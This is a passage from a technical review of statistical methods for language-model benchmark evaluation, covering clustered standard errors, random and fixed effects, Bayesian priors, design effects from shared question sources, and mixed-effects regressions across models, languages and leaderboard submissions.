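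Newer estimators have the same problem. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (Karim, MacKinnon and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular method for studying policies that regions adopt at different times. It found that having few clusters, or few treated ones, harmed inference at least as much as it did with older methods. The jackknife helped greatly, though not always when very few clusters were treated.

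### Clustering by items and studies at once

Multiway clustering, the crossed version of the cluster-robust formula, allows for correlation in two directions. For the average of the invented table, clustering by items and set-ups gives a standard error of 4.5 points, or 5.3 with the usual correction for few clusters, while the random-effects model gives 5.9. The uncorrected figure is too small mainly because the four item averages lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. Their squared deviations from their own mean are, on average, only three quarters as large as those from the true mean, and the same is true of the set-up averages. The formula also subtracts a term, so it can produce a negative variance in small tables.

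When standard errors are clustered by two groupings and one has very few groups, clustering by that grouping may contribute almost nothing. For example, in a regression with a separate coefficient for each training regime, the residuals for each regime add up to exactly zero. Clustering by regime then contributes nothing, even though the output describes the standard errors as clustered by both regime and item. Having many items doesn't fix this.

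*Inference in Differences-in-Differences* (Ferman, 2019) describes a more basic limit. When economists compare regions before and after some of them adopt a policy, the errors may be correlated both over time and between regions. The paper shows that no method can deal with both kinds of correlation without strong assumptions about at least one. An unobserved factor that raises the outcome in all the treated regions at once looks just like an effect of the policy. Benchmark data have the same weakness if the teams that fine-tune their models also tend to prepare their data more carefully.

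In Ferman's simulations with American survey data, ignoring the correlation between regions did little harm when the treated and untreated regions were similar, or when the periods were close together. It caused severe errors when neither was true. This is a reason to compare training regimes within the same studies and on the same benchmark items, which leaves fewer unobserved differences that the standard error must account for.

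Analysts sometimes add robust standard errors to a model with crossed random effects to guard against misspecification. The theory behind these standard errors assumes that a coefficient's total error is a sum of separate contributions from independent clusters. This is easy to arrange in ordinary regression, where each row's contribution depends only on its own error and predictors. Random-effects estimation also weights each row by its correlations with others. These weights connect only rows from the same study if studies are nested and independent, but they can connect rows across the whole table if studies share items. In that case, the coefficient's total error no longer splits into independent contributions.

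James (2024), in the mailing-list thread *robust error is smaller than model-based error*, wrote that, as far as he knew, multiway clustering had been worked out only for ordinary regression, and that it was not obvious how to extend it to crossed random effects. He advised building and checking the specification carefully, then relying on the model's own standard errors. A mailing-list reply is weak evidence about a whole literature, but the simulations by Williams and colleagues, in which robust errors halved the width of the intervals, also support his advice.

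### Fixed or random effects for a small factor

The choice between fixed and random effects should depend on the claim the analyst wants to make. A common rule of thumb is to use fixed effects for a factor with fewer than about five members, but five is not a sharp threshold. The upper limit for the standard deviation falls gradually, from 3.7 times the estimate with four members to 2.9 with five and 2.0 with eight.

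For the invented table, fixed effects support the claim that model A outscored model B by 12 points in study 1, with a standard error of about 1 point, for new exam questions of the same kind. They support no claim about a fifth set-up. With random effects, the analyst can make such a claim, but it will be vague. The 95% interval for a new set-up's average on the same four items is

70 ± 3.18 × 7.3 × √(1 + 1/4)

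or 44 to 96. This covers almost every result that anyone would have expected before seeing the data.

Training regimes belong among the fixed effects because analysts usually want to compare them. Whether studies should be fixed or random effects depends on the predictor. If every study tests both protocols and there are only a few studies, fixed effects for studies are safer because the model then compares the protocols only within studies. With random effects, a singular fit that estimates the between-study variance as zero lets differences between studies affect the comparison. However, a claim about other studies still depends on how much the protocol's benefit varies between studies, and four studies provide only three degrees of freedom for estimating that variation.

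If each study uses a single protocol, a model can estimate the effect of protocol only if it treats studies as random effects. With four studies, this leaves two degrees of freedom, so an effect must be at least 4.3 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level.

### Priors on the spread between clusters

Bayesian estimation starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is before the analyst sees the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior distribution, and the middle 95% of the posterior is a 95% credible interval. Here the important prior is on the standard deviation between clusters.

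The four set-up averages of 62, 66, 74 and 78 show how much the choice of prior can matter. A flat prior treats all standard deviations as equally plausible, however large. A half-normal prior with a scale of 5 points makes values near zero the most plausible and puts 95% of the probability below 9.8 points. Both analyses use a flat prior for the average. The claim concerns new set-ups on the same four items. The rows for eight and 30 set-ups assume the same mean and the same observed standard deviation of 7.3 points.

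| Set-ups | Flat prior | Half-normal prior | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 ± 19.2 | 70 ± 7.4 | 70 ± 11.6 |
| 8 | 70 ± 6.8 | 70 ± 5.2 | 70 ± 6.1 |
| 30 | 70 ± 2.8 | 70 ± 2.7 | 70 ± 2.7 |

With 30 set-ups, the choice of prior hardly matters. With four, the interval is 2.6 times as wide under the flat prior as under the half-normal prior, and we can't tell from the data which is right. With two, the flat prior gives no usable answer.

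Priors are most useful when there are only a few studies or training regimes, because the other methods are weakest there. The posterior covers a range of possible standard deviations rather than a single value, so the interval can't collapse as it does in a singular fit. A prior can also incorporate existing knowledge. For example, the standard deviation of percentages can't exceed 50 points, and earlier evaluations may show that teams testing the same model rarely get results more than a few points apart.

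A researcher who wants a narrow interval can get one by choosing a narrow prior, but a flat prior isn't neutral either. In the example with four set-ups, it leaves an 18% posterior probability that the standard deviation exceeds 20 points, which few people who work with benchmarks would believe. With three to eight clusters, a Bayesian analysis should therefore report the interval under at least two defensible priors, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the prior.

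### Small benchmarks for language models

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue for Bayesian intervals on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. Many recent benchmarks are too small for this approximation to be reliable. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories have fewer than three problems.

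Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with independent questions, drawing 100 true accuracies at random and generating 200 sets of answers for each. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower on smaller benchmarks. If a model answers every question correctly, the usual interval has zero width. For 20 correct answers out of 20, a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior on accuracy runs from 84% to almost 100%. The Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian formula, is nearly the same in this case and performed about as well in the simulations.

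Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. They used 2, 6, 20 or 60 clusters of five questions each. In each simulated benchmark, the model had an overall accuracy and a separate accuracy for each cluster. A parameter d, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, determined how close the cluster accuracies were to the overall accuracy. The intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d), which averages about 0.6, so answers within a cluster are very strongly correlated.

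To calculate the Bayesian interval, Bowyer and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of overall accuracy and d from the priors. They weighted each pair by how probable it made the observed number of correct answers in every cluster, resampled the accuracies using those weights and took the middle 95%. The slowest calculation took a fifth of a second. Of all the methods tested, only this one had the right coverage at every benchmark size. Cluster-robust standard errors and a bootstrap over clusters both had too little coverage on small benchmarks.

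The comparison favours the Bayesian method because its prior for d was the same distribution that had generated the data. Bowyer and colleagues tested a wrong prior for accuracy, and the clustered method still did well, but they did not test a wrong prior for d. Two clusters provide very little information about d, so the interval depends heavily on the prior, which a real analyst would have to guess.

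The cluster-robust intervals used the ordinary formula and normal critical values. The t distribution would require a critical value of 12.7 for two clusters and 2.57 for six, instead of 1.96. Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered questions of this kind, but they did not test CR2 or the cluster jackknife. Their results are good evidence against uncorrected cluster-robust intervals on small benchmarks. They did not test how well a Bayesian interval works when its prior for the spread between clusters is wrong.

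## Questions that share a source: evidence from item-level results

When the data have one row per answer, an analyst can measure how strongly answers about the same source agree. A source is whatever several questions share, such as a reading passage, a template or a software repository. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures this agreement, ranges from almost zero to about 0.9 in the benchmarks researchers have examined, so a rule of thumb is little use.

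### How strongly answers about one source agree

For a model's average score, the cluster-robust formula that Miller recommends is

clustered variance = naive variance + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of questions, s̄ is the average score, and sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same cluster. The sum covers every such pair twice, once in each order.

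Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly. A right answer lies 0.3 above the average and a wrong one 0.7 below it. Two right answers about the same passage contribute 0.09 to the sum, two wrong ones contribute 0.49, and one of each contributes −0.21. If answers about a passage were independent, these cases would occur 49%, 9% and 42% of the time, and the contributions would average zero. If the model always got both right or both wrong, the second question would add no information, and the contributions would average 0.21, the full variance of a single answer.

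Miller applied the formula to results for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Implied ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
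| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

The last column can be calculated from the others if all clusters are the same size, which is true of MGSM but only roughly true of DROP and RACE-H. Both of these are reading tests, but ignoring the passages makes the standard error three times too small for DROP and hardly changes it for RACE-H. DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H about three, which explains only part of the difference. With three questions per passage and its ICC of 0.54, DROP would still have a ratio of about 1.5. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals in the Llama 3 technical report are probably too narrow for reading tests.

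Questions that a program generates from a common rule can be far more alike. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether models can recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, with about 45 questions per rule. Across 30 models, the ICC ranged from 0.87 to 0.91. The design effect was about 40, so the benchmark's roughly 5,000 questions were equivalent to about 130 independent ones. For a model that scores 75%, accounting for this widens the 95% interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

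At the other extreme, *JudgeSense* (2026) found that clustering made no practical difference. It measures how much the wording of a prompt affects models that judge other models' answers. Its 250 relevance items came from 50 topics and its 250 factuality items from 125 records, but drawing whole records instead of single items in the bootstrap changed none of the conclusions. For two tasks, a script had initially ignored the field that identified each item's source, so the intervals it labelled as clustered by source were actually clustered by item.

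### Gaps between models on shared questions

*DiagnosticIQ* infers from the wider interval that its questions cannot distinguish three leading models, which scored within a point of each other. But ±7.5 is the uncertainty of one model's score, and a hard rule lowers every model's score. The uncertainty of the gap between two models depends on how strongly the differences between their scores cluster by rule. That clustering can be much weaker than the clustering of the scores themselves or, occasionally, just as strong.

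Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, examined such gaps for six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers 14 subjects. The models' accuracies were close together, between 23.8% and 29.1%. The specification treats models as fixed effects and has shifts for subjects and for questions within subjects:

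```
score ~ model + (1 | subject) + (1 | subject:question)
```

The first attempt left out the last term. These are the results with and without it:

| Random effects | Subject variance | Question variance | Leftover variance | Standard error of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects only | 0.0110 | – | 0.1834 | 0.0157 |
| Subjects and questions | 0.0106 | 0.0572 | 0.1265 | 0.0130 |

A paired test, which subtracts one model's score from the other's on every question, gave a standard error of 0.0128 for the pair with the largest gap. The full specification therefore agrees with this simpler test, while the subject-only version nearly treats the models as if they had answered different questions.

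Leaving out the shift for questions made standard errors too large here, whereas leaving out a grouping factor made them too small in most of the simulations above. Every model answered every question, so question difficulty cancels out of the gaps between models. Without a shift for questions, however, the question variance of 0.0572 is included in the leftover error. The standard error of a gap is √(2 × leftover variance / 1,497), which gives 0.0157 with the larger leftover variance and 0.0130 with the smaller. Adding subjects alone barely helps, since they account for only about 0.01 of the variance. Mandujano Reyes suggests checking whether the standard error of a gap is close to the unpaired one. If it is, the specification probably lacks the term that pairs the observations.

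Six models form 15 pairs, and five of those pairs differed significantly at the 5% level. Testing so many pairs makes a false positive more likely. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference in 19% of 2,000 simulated datasets. Three pairs remained significant after the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, here giving 0.0033. With the mixed specification, only two did. The third narrowly missed, with a p-value of 0.0034, and stayed significant under Tukey's less strict correction, so whether it counts as significant means little.

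All these tests assume that the subject shift is the same for every model, and this assumption matters more than the choice of correction. It makes the subject shift cancel out of the gaps between models, along with the question shifts. Mandujano Reyes presents the specification as a generalisation of Miller's clustered formula for differences, but it can't reproduce clustering in the differences without a separate shift for each combination of model and subject, `(1 | subject:model)`.

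*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured this clustering on the full MMLU-Pro, for nine pairs of models with adjacent ranks in the top ten. The median ICC of the differences was 0.001. Even an ICC this small gives a design effect of 1.88, because each subject has about 859 questions. Two pairs had design effects of 6.7 and 31.5, because a few subjects accounted for most of the gap between the models. These estimates are uncertain because there are only 14 subjects.

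Mandujano Reyes's smaller sample has about 107 questions per subject. An ICC of 0.001 would hardly change the standard error there, but the highest value in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, 0.036, would more than double it. Even the largest gap among the six models, 5.3 points, would then no longer be significant. Someone who cares only about these 14 subjects in these proportions can ignore this increase, but it matters for the claim that one model is generally better at academic questions.

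Random-effects software can also miss clustering. In an early version of another simulation, Mandujano Reyes fitted a specification to weakly clustered right-or-wrong answers and got a singular fit, with both variance components estimated at zero. Miller's formula doesn't depend on these variance estimates, so it is also worth calculating when there are many clusters.

### A hundred problems from ten templates

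People who build or run a benchmark choose how many sources to use as well as how many questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) held the number of questions constant and varied the number of sources. One test used GSM-Symbolic, which turns school maths problems into templates and generates variants of each. A small maths model attempted 20 variants of each of 250 templates, 64 times per variant. Qiu then drew 1,000 evaluations of 100 problems for each number of source templates and measured how much the average score varied between draws.

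| Templates | Variants of each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the naive interval | Coverage of a bootstrap over templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

All four plans have the same number of problems, and the naive interval is about 13.5 points wide in each. With ten templates, this interval misses the whole pool's score about half the time. A ten-point gap between two systems' scores could easily be chance if each score came from a different set of ten templates. This is unusually good evidence because Qiu could compare the intervals with a known target, much as in a simulation, but with real answers.

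Templates are an extreme case, with an ICC of about 0.74. The second test used the published results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. For a typical system, differences between repositories accounted for only 3.4% of the variance. The standard deviation of a score based on 40 tasks was 7.1 points when the tasks were chosen at random and 9.0 points when 20 came from each of two repositories. The naive interval remained fairly reliable, covering the target 83% of the time even when all 40 tasks came from one repository.

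The bootstrap over repositories, which is meant to correct for clustering, did much worse than the method that ignored the clusters. Its coverage was 0.91 with eight repositories, 0.82 with four, 0.53 with two and 0.00 with one. With one repository, every draw returns the same 40 tasks, so the interval has zero width. With two, the only information about how repositories differ is the gap between those two, which may be tiny by chance.

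### Borrowing the variance from earlier results

The missing information is often available elsewhere. SWE-bench publishes which tasks each earlier system solved, so an analyst can estimate the ICC between tasks from the same repository before running a new system. The analyst then only has to multiply the naive standard error by the square root of the design effect. For ten GSM-Symbolic templates with ten variants each, the naive standard error is about 3.4 points and the multiplier is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77, which gives 9.4 points, close to the 9.2 that Qiu measured.

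Qiu tested this by estimating the ICC from one part of the data and checking the intervals on another. The estimate used 15 of the 100 original maths problems behind the templates for GSM-Symbolic, and ten randomly chosen systems for SWE-bench, with the other 119 held back. On the plans that concentrated questions on fewer sources, the adjusted intervals had coverage of 0.93 to 0.98 for GSM-Symbolic and 0.94 to 0.95 for SWE-bench, including the plan with one repository. Three earlier systems predicted the spread of scores nearly as well as ten. The method works much like an informative prior on the variance between clusters, but its information comes from data that a sceptical reader can inspect.

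Predicting the spread in advance, to decide how many sources to use, also requires the size of the pool. If an evaluator draws t of the T available sources at random, the part of the variance that comes from differences between sources is

(1 − t/T) × B/t

where B is the variance between sources. Drawing eight of ten eligible repositories leaves only a fifth of the usual amount, because few repositories remain that could have been chosen instead. Five tasks from each of eight repositories therefore gave a slightly *smaller* standard deviation than 40 random tasks, by about 4%. Predictions without the factor (1 − t/T) were wrong by 13% to 21% on GSM-Symbolic and 25% to 35% on SWE-bench. The factor belongs in the calculation only if the claim concerns that pool. For new templates of the same kind, the evaluator has used up none of the supply, however many are in the sample.

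A team that wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points on GSM-Symbolic could use two variants of each of 50 templates. Five variants of each of 20 templates would give a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and increasing to ten variants per template would reduce that by only about 2%. The pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in one evaluation, so a pilot makes sense only if the team will reuse the estimate.

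An ICC estimated for one model on one benchmark may not apply to another model or benchmark. For the middle 90% of systems on SWE-bench, the ICC ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. Qiu tested only one model on GSM-Symbolic and doesn't show that the model's ICC would suit another. The adjustment also failed for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was only 0.76 with ten templates, partly because 15 original problems were too few to estimate that score's ICC. The estimate ranged from 0.00 to 0.61, depending on which problems were in the pilot.

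Qiu's first analysis also had overlap between the pilot and test data. The benchmark has three difficulty levels, and templates at different levels can come from the same original problem. Splitting the templates separately within each level therefore put variants of most pilot problems into the test data. Removing this overlap left the results for ordinary scores unchanged but lowered the coverage for the 16-attempt score, from 0.80 to 0.76 with ten templates. Part of that drop may be due to the new pilot having fewer distinct problems. For any benchmark that rewrites older questions, the source label should identify the original question.

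### A good fit does not prove shared sources

The adjustment can work even when the questions share no source. MATH-500 has 500 maths problems without source labels, so Qiu grouped them into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Each simulated evaluation used all the problems from 12 of these groups. With each group treated as a source, the design effect predicted a standard deviation 3.14 times the baseline, and the measured ratio was 2.87. The adjustment raised coverage from 0.58 to 0.95.

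The scores varied because some draws contained more hard problems than others, so this isn't strong evidence of clustering by source. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and difficulty the same in every draw, the unadjusted interval had coverage of 0.99. The design effect is an accounting identity, so it fits whenever a grouping explains some of the variance, whatever the reason. The remedy depends on the reason, since an evaluator can fix the mix of difficulty in advance but can remove the effect of a template's peculiarities only by using more templates.

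Difficulty explains much of the clustering on SWE-bench too. After Qiu adjusted for how many other systems had solved each task, the median ICC between tasks from the same repository fell from 0.034 to 0.012. To test whether shared sources matter, an analyst should therefore first hold difficulty and subject constant, then estimate the ICC from the labels that still vary.

### Hierarchical Bayesian specifications

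*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, represents several levels of grouping at once. Its models can nest repeated attempts in questions, questions in benchmarks, and benchmarks in domains such as coding. Each level has its own variance component with a prior. The models express accuracy, p, on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), which keeps predicted accuracies between 0 and 1. Partial pooling moves each benchmark's estimate part of the way towards the average of its domain, and further when the benchmark has fewer questions.

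Luettgau and colleagues first estimate the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their Bayesian estimates are 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Naive 95% intervals calculated from the same counts are practically identical, at 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues regard the ordinary standard errors as overconfident and note that they are much narrower than the Bayesian intervals, but a bar of one standard error on each side is about half as wide as a 95% interval in any analysis.

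That is no surprise, because a hierarchical specification corrects only for the groups it includes, and this one has a shift for each domain but none for passages or questions. Half of the reasoning questions come from RACE-H, where several questions share a passage.

The estimate of overall accuracy differs more. The simple average over all questions is 78%, since most are reasoning questions, whereas the hierarchical estimate lies about halfway between the two domains. The simple average measures how the model does on this particular mix of questions, which is a different quantity, though Luettgau and colleagues call it an overestimate. The interval around the hierarchical estimate also depends heavily on the prior, because data from only two domains contain almost no information about how much domains vary. The prior puts 95% of its probability on between-domain standard deviations below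 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but the two domains are 1.8 apart.

In the second example, GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one coding benchmark and one reading benchmark, and ordinary t-tests gave the same result. Neither analysis paired the two models' answers to each question, so both probably lost the kind of precision that Mandujano Reyes recovered by including a question term.

The third example best supports the framework. It contains 11,650 attempts by four models at 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with two of the models running at several levels of reasoning effort. Models tended to succeed on all their attempts at a task or on none, so the ten repeats at each setting added much less information than ten new tasks would have. An ordinary binomial specification can't easily produce so many success rates of zero or one. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial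 specification, which fitted much better. It draws a separate success rate for each combination of model, task and reasoning effort from a distribution around the predicted rate. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every difficulty level, and it helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but not clearly on hard ones.

In this framework, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform equally well if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule needs caution because, with only a handful of tasks, both intervals are wide and one can easily lie inside the other even when the models differ a lot. To support a claim of equal performance, it is better to compare an interval for the difference between the models with the smallest gap that would matter in practice.

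A 2026 paper, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, uses the same software to compare four methods on question-and-answer benchmarks and an agent benchmark: naive intervals, a bootstrap over items, a bootstrap over clusters, and hierarchical Bayesian specifications. The first two methods ignore the grouping and gave biased estimates that could make models look different when they are not. The cluster bootstrap allowed for the grouping, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

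Stable estimates are valuable when a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars, but they aren't necessarily accurate. A prior stabilizes estimates whether or not it is right, and a very strong one would barely let them change. Qiu's comparison with held-out results is a more demanding test, because it can show that an interval misses the held-out result.

### Guessing the clusters from the text

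Many benchmarks don't record which questions share a source. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) inferred the clusters from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar texts close together. They found some clumping in the embeddings of all 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks they examined.

Their method works as follows:

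1. draw a possible number of clusters from a prior;
2. group the most similar prompts until that many clusters remain;
3. estimate one success rate for each cluster, shared by all its prompts;
4. average the rates, with equal weight for every cluster; and
5. repeat this 10,000 times, giving more weight to groupings that make the observed results more probable.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested inferred clusters on four sets of 36 to 64 prompts designed to make a model misbehave, using two small models and 25 runs of each prompt. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Using the inferred clusters also reduced the average error in predicting results for prompts left out of the analysis by 4% to 73%. Hand-labelled clusters usually reduced the error further, but the inferred clusters gave smaller errors on prompts that ask for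 terminal control codes.

The choice of embedding can matter as much as the decision to cluster. For prompts that tell the Mamba model to repeat a word forever, clusters from a neural embedding reduced the error by 37%, clusters based on word counts by 6%, and human labels by 57%. Without human labels, an analyst wouldn't know which clustering to trust, although predictions for held-out prompts offer some guidance.

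Weighting clusters equally changes the estimate itself. If 40 of 58 prompts are near-copies of one attack, the simple average mostly describes that attack, while the cluster average counts it once. For the control-code prompts, Mamba's average success rate fell from 31% to 26% when the neural embedding defined the clusters, and to 20% when human labels did. Equal weighting improves the estimate if the near-copies are an accident of how someone wrote the benchmark, but distorts it if they reflect how often real attackers use that approach.

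A more serious problem is that the intervals from the neural embedding were narrower than the naive ones for all four attacks and both models, although correcting for dependence should normally widen the interval for an average. For Mamba and the control codes, the interval shrank from 22–40% to 24–28%, and with human labels it ran from 20% to 20%. This happened because the specification has no distribution from which new clusters could be drawn. Its intervals measure how precisely 25 runs estimate the success rates of these particular clusters, so they support only a narrow claim about these prompts. A claim about attacks of this kind in general would require a variance component for clusters, as in *HiBayES*.

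Similar wording only suggests that questions belong in the same cluster. Similarity in the *scores* inflates the standard error, and it can vary considerably between benchmarks whose questions share passages, as it does between DROP and RACE-H. An analyst can still use guessed clusters in Miller's formula. Grouping unrelated questions does little harm as long as many clusters remain, because the added products average about zero. But splitting up related questions makes the standard error too small, because it leaves out products that are mostly positive.

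## Regressions across many models, languages and papers

Most of the item-level studies compared a few models on one benchmark. Other researchers have fitted regressions to data from dozens of languages, thousands of models or a set of published papers. None of them included every grouping factor in their data, and the factor they left out is often the one with the fewest members.

### Seven models in about sixty languages

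Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, investigated why language models do worse in some languages than in others. They tested seven open models on nine benchmarks of understanding, covering 63 languages, and six of reasoning, covering 62. (An appendix gives 54 languages and about 18 benchmarks, apparently counting three for text generation.) Each row is the accuracy of one model on one benchmark in one language, which makes roughly 1,250 rows for understanding and 780 for reasoning. The specification is

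```
score ~ benchmark + language features + fertility + similarity
        + (1 | language) + (1 | model) + (1 | model:language)
        + (1 | benchmark:language) + (1 | benchmark:model)
        + (0 + fertility | model)
```

Benchmarks are fixed effects, while languages, models and all pairs of factors have random effects. The last term gives each model its own slope for fertility, the average number of pieces into which its tokenizer splits a word. There is no three-way interaction because each combination of benchmark, language and model has only one row.

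| Source of variance | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| Benchmark-by-model | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Fertility slopes | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Model-by-language | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| Benchmark-by-language | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Languages (after features) | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Leftover error | 6.3% | 13.8% |

A model that does well on one understanding benchmark tends to do well on the others, but models' strengths in reasoning vary by benchmark. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that a single average for multilingual reasoning is misleading. The choice of benchmarks probably explains part of the contrast. Five of the nine understanding benchmarks are versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, so a model that is particularly good at MMLU questions does well on all five, which looks like general ability. The reasoning benchmarks are more mixed, covering both school maths and commonsense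 questions.

Seven models are also too few to estimate the first row of the table well. The estimated standard deviation between models on understanding is 15 points, but with six degrees of freedom the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 33 points. If the estimates of the other components are right, the models' share of the variance could be anywhere from half to over 90%.

The strongest predictor was similarity, which measures how closely a model's internal representation of a language resembles its representation of English. An increase of one standard deviation went with 6.5 more points of accuracy on understanding (90% interval 5.1 to 7.9) and 9.4 on reasoning (7.4 to 11.6). These intervals assume the benefit is the same for every model. Uppadhyay and colleagues measured similarity separately for each model, so its effect could easily vary between models, although they argue that only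 fertility needs a slope per model because the other predictors describe the language alone. If the slopes for similarity varied as much as those for fertility did on reasoning (a standard deviation of 5.8 points), the 90% interval for reasoning would widen to about 4.5 to 14.3, which is still clearly positive.

Uppadhyay and colleagues also report that features such as script, language family and available digital resources explain 79% of the variance between languages on understanding (57% to 93%) and 92% on reasoning (73% to 99%). By one of the paper's counts, the 63 languages have about 18 scripts and 19 families, so the regression has more than half as many coefficients as languages. The same approach failed on the text-generation benchmarks, which covered 12 Indian languages. Nine of the ten scripts were each used by only one language, so the script's coefficient and the language's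 random effect described the same difference. Adding the features raised the standard deviation between languages from 1.4 points to 30.4, when it should have lowered it.

### Models from the same family

The seven models come from only four developers, with two each from Qwen, Cohere and Sarvam, and the specification has no term for developer. On understanding, the two Qwen models averaged 74% and 53% and the two Sarvam models 59% and 35%, so models from the same developer differed about as much as models from different ones. However, the larger model in each pair has 3 to 30 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output) as the smaller, and this difference in size could hide similarities between models from the same developer.

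Models of the same size from the same family score similarly. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages for *INCLUDE-2.0* and tested models on the originals and on English translations. The four versions of Tiny Aya, a small Cohere model, scored 34.9%, 35.4%, 36.6% and 37.0% on the originals, while open models as a whole ranged from 34.7% to 67.3%. Counting Tiny Aya as four models adds little information beyond counting it once.

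Developers usually train the members of a model family on much the same text, with similar methods and often the same tokenizer. Some members start from the same base checkpoint, a saved state of a trained model. If the training text contained little Yoruba, for example, the whole family will probably do badly in Yoruba.

Romanou and colleagues included families in a regression that asks whether larger models have a smaller gap between English and the original language. They used only questions whose answers don't depend on the region. Each row records whether one model answered one item correctly in one of the two versions, and the coefficients are on the log-odds scale:

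```
correct ~ log(size) * original + (1 + log(size) | family)
          + (1 | language) + (1 | item)
```

Here `original` is 1 for the original language and 0 for English. Romanou and colleagues fitted the regression with and without the item effects.

| Coefficient | With item effects | Without item effects |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.43 (0.14 to 0.73) | 0.34 (0.06 to 0.62) |
| Original language | −0.37 (−0.62 to −0.14) | −0.29 (−0.52 to −0.06) |
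| Size × original language | 0.08 (−0.21 to 0.45) | 0.06 (−0.27 to 0.38) |

For a typical item and a model of average size, switching from English to the original language reduces the chance of a correct answer from about 54% to 45%. The last row does not establish whether the gap narrows as models grow. Leaving out the items also made every coefficient about a quarter smaller. In the earlier simulations, omitting a factor hardly affected the coefficients, but those were linear regressions. On the log-odds scale, averaging over easy and hard items flattens the relationship with every predictor.

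The regression covers 22 checkpoints but only six families:

| Family | Checkpoints | Slope for size |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 2 | 0.08 |
| Aya Expanse | 2 | 0.28 |
| Gemma | 6 | 0.57 |
| Llama | 2 | 0.34 |
| Mistral | 2 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | 8 | 0.32 |

Four of the slopes each depend on a single comparison, such as Llama with 8 billion parameters against Llama with 70 billion. Because Qwen and Gemma supply most of the checkpoints, the effective number of families is about 4.2 if each checkpoint counts equally. Testing more sizes of Qwen would improve the estimate for Qwen but add little information about how accuracy grows with size in other families.

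The specification leaves out a shift for each model and assumes that the gap between English and the original is the same in every language and family. But over all questions, the gap was 12 points for the smaller Llama model and 3 for the largest Qwen 3 model. Without a term for this variation, each of a model's many answers counts as separate evidence on whether size narrows the gap, although there are only 22 models. Adding the missing terms would probably widen the interval, which already includes zero, so the conclusion would stand.

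### Four thousand submissions to a leaderboard

A large dataset can contain few independent models. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. The researchers warn that many submissions are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so popular model families have too much influence on the results.

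Hardy and colleagues used generalizability theory to divide the variance in benchmark scores among four crossed factors: architecture, benchmark, contributor (a grouping based on who submitted the model) and deployment type, such as chat-tuned or merged. Each row of data is one submission's score on one benchmark. Their specification has 14 random effects, one for each factor and one for each combination of two or three factors. The combination of all four is part of the residual error.

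| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% |
| Ten interactions together | 27.3% |
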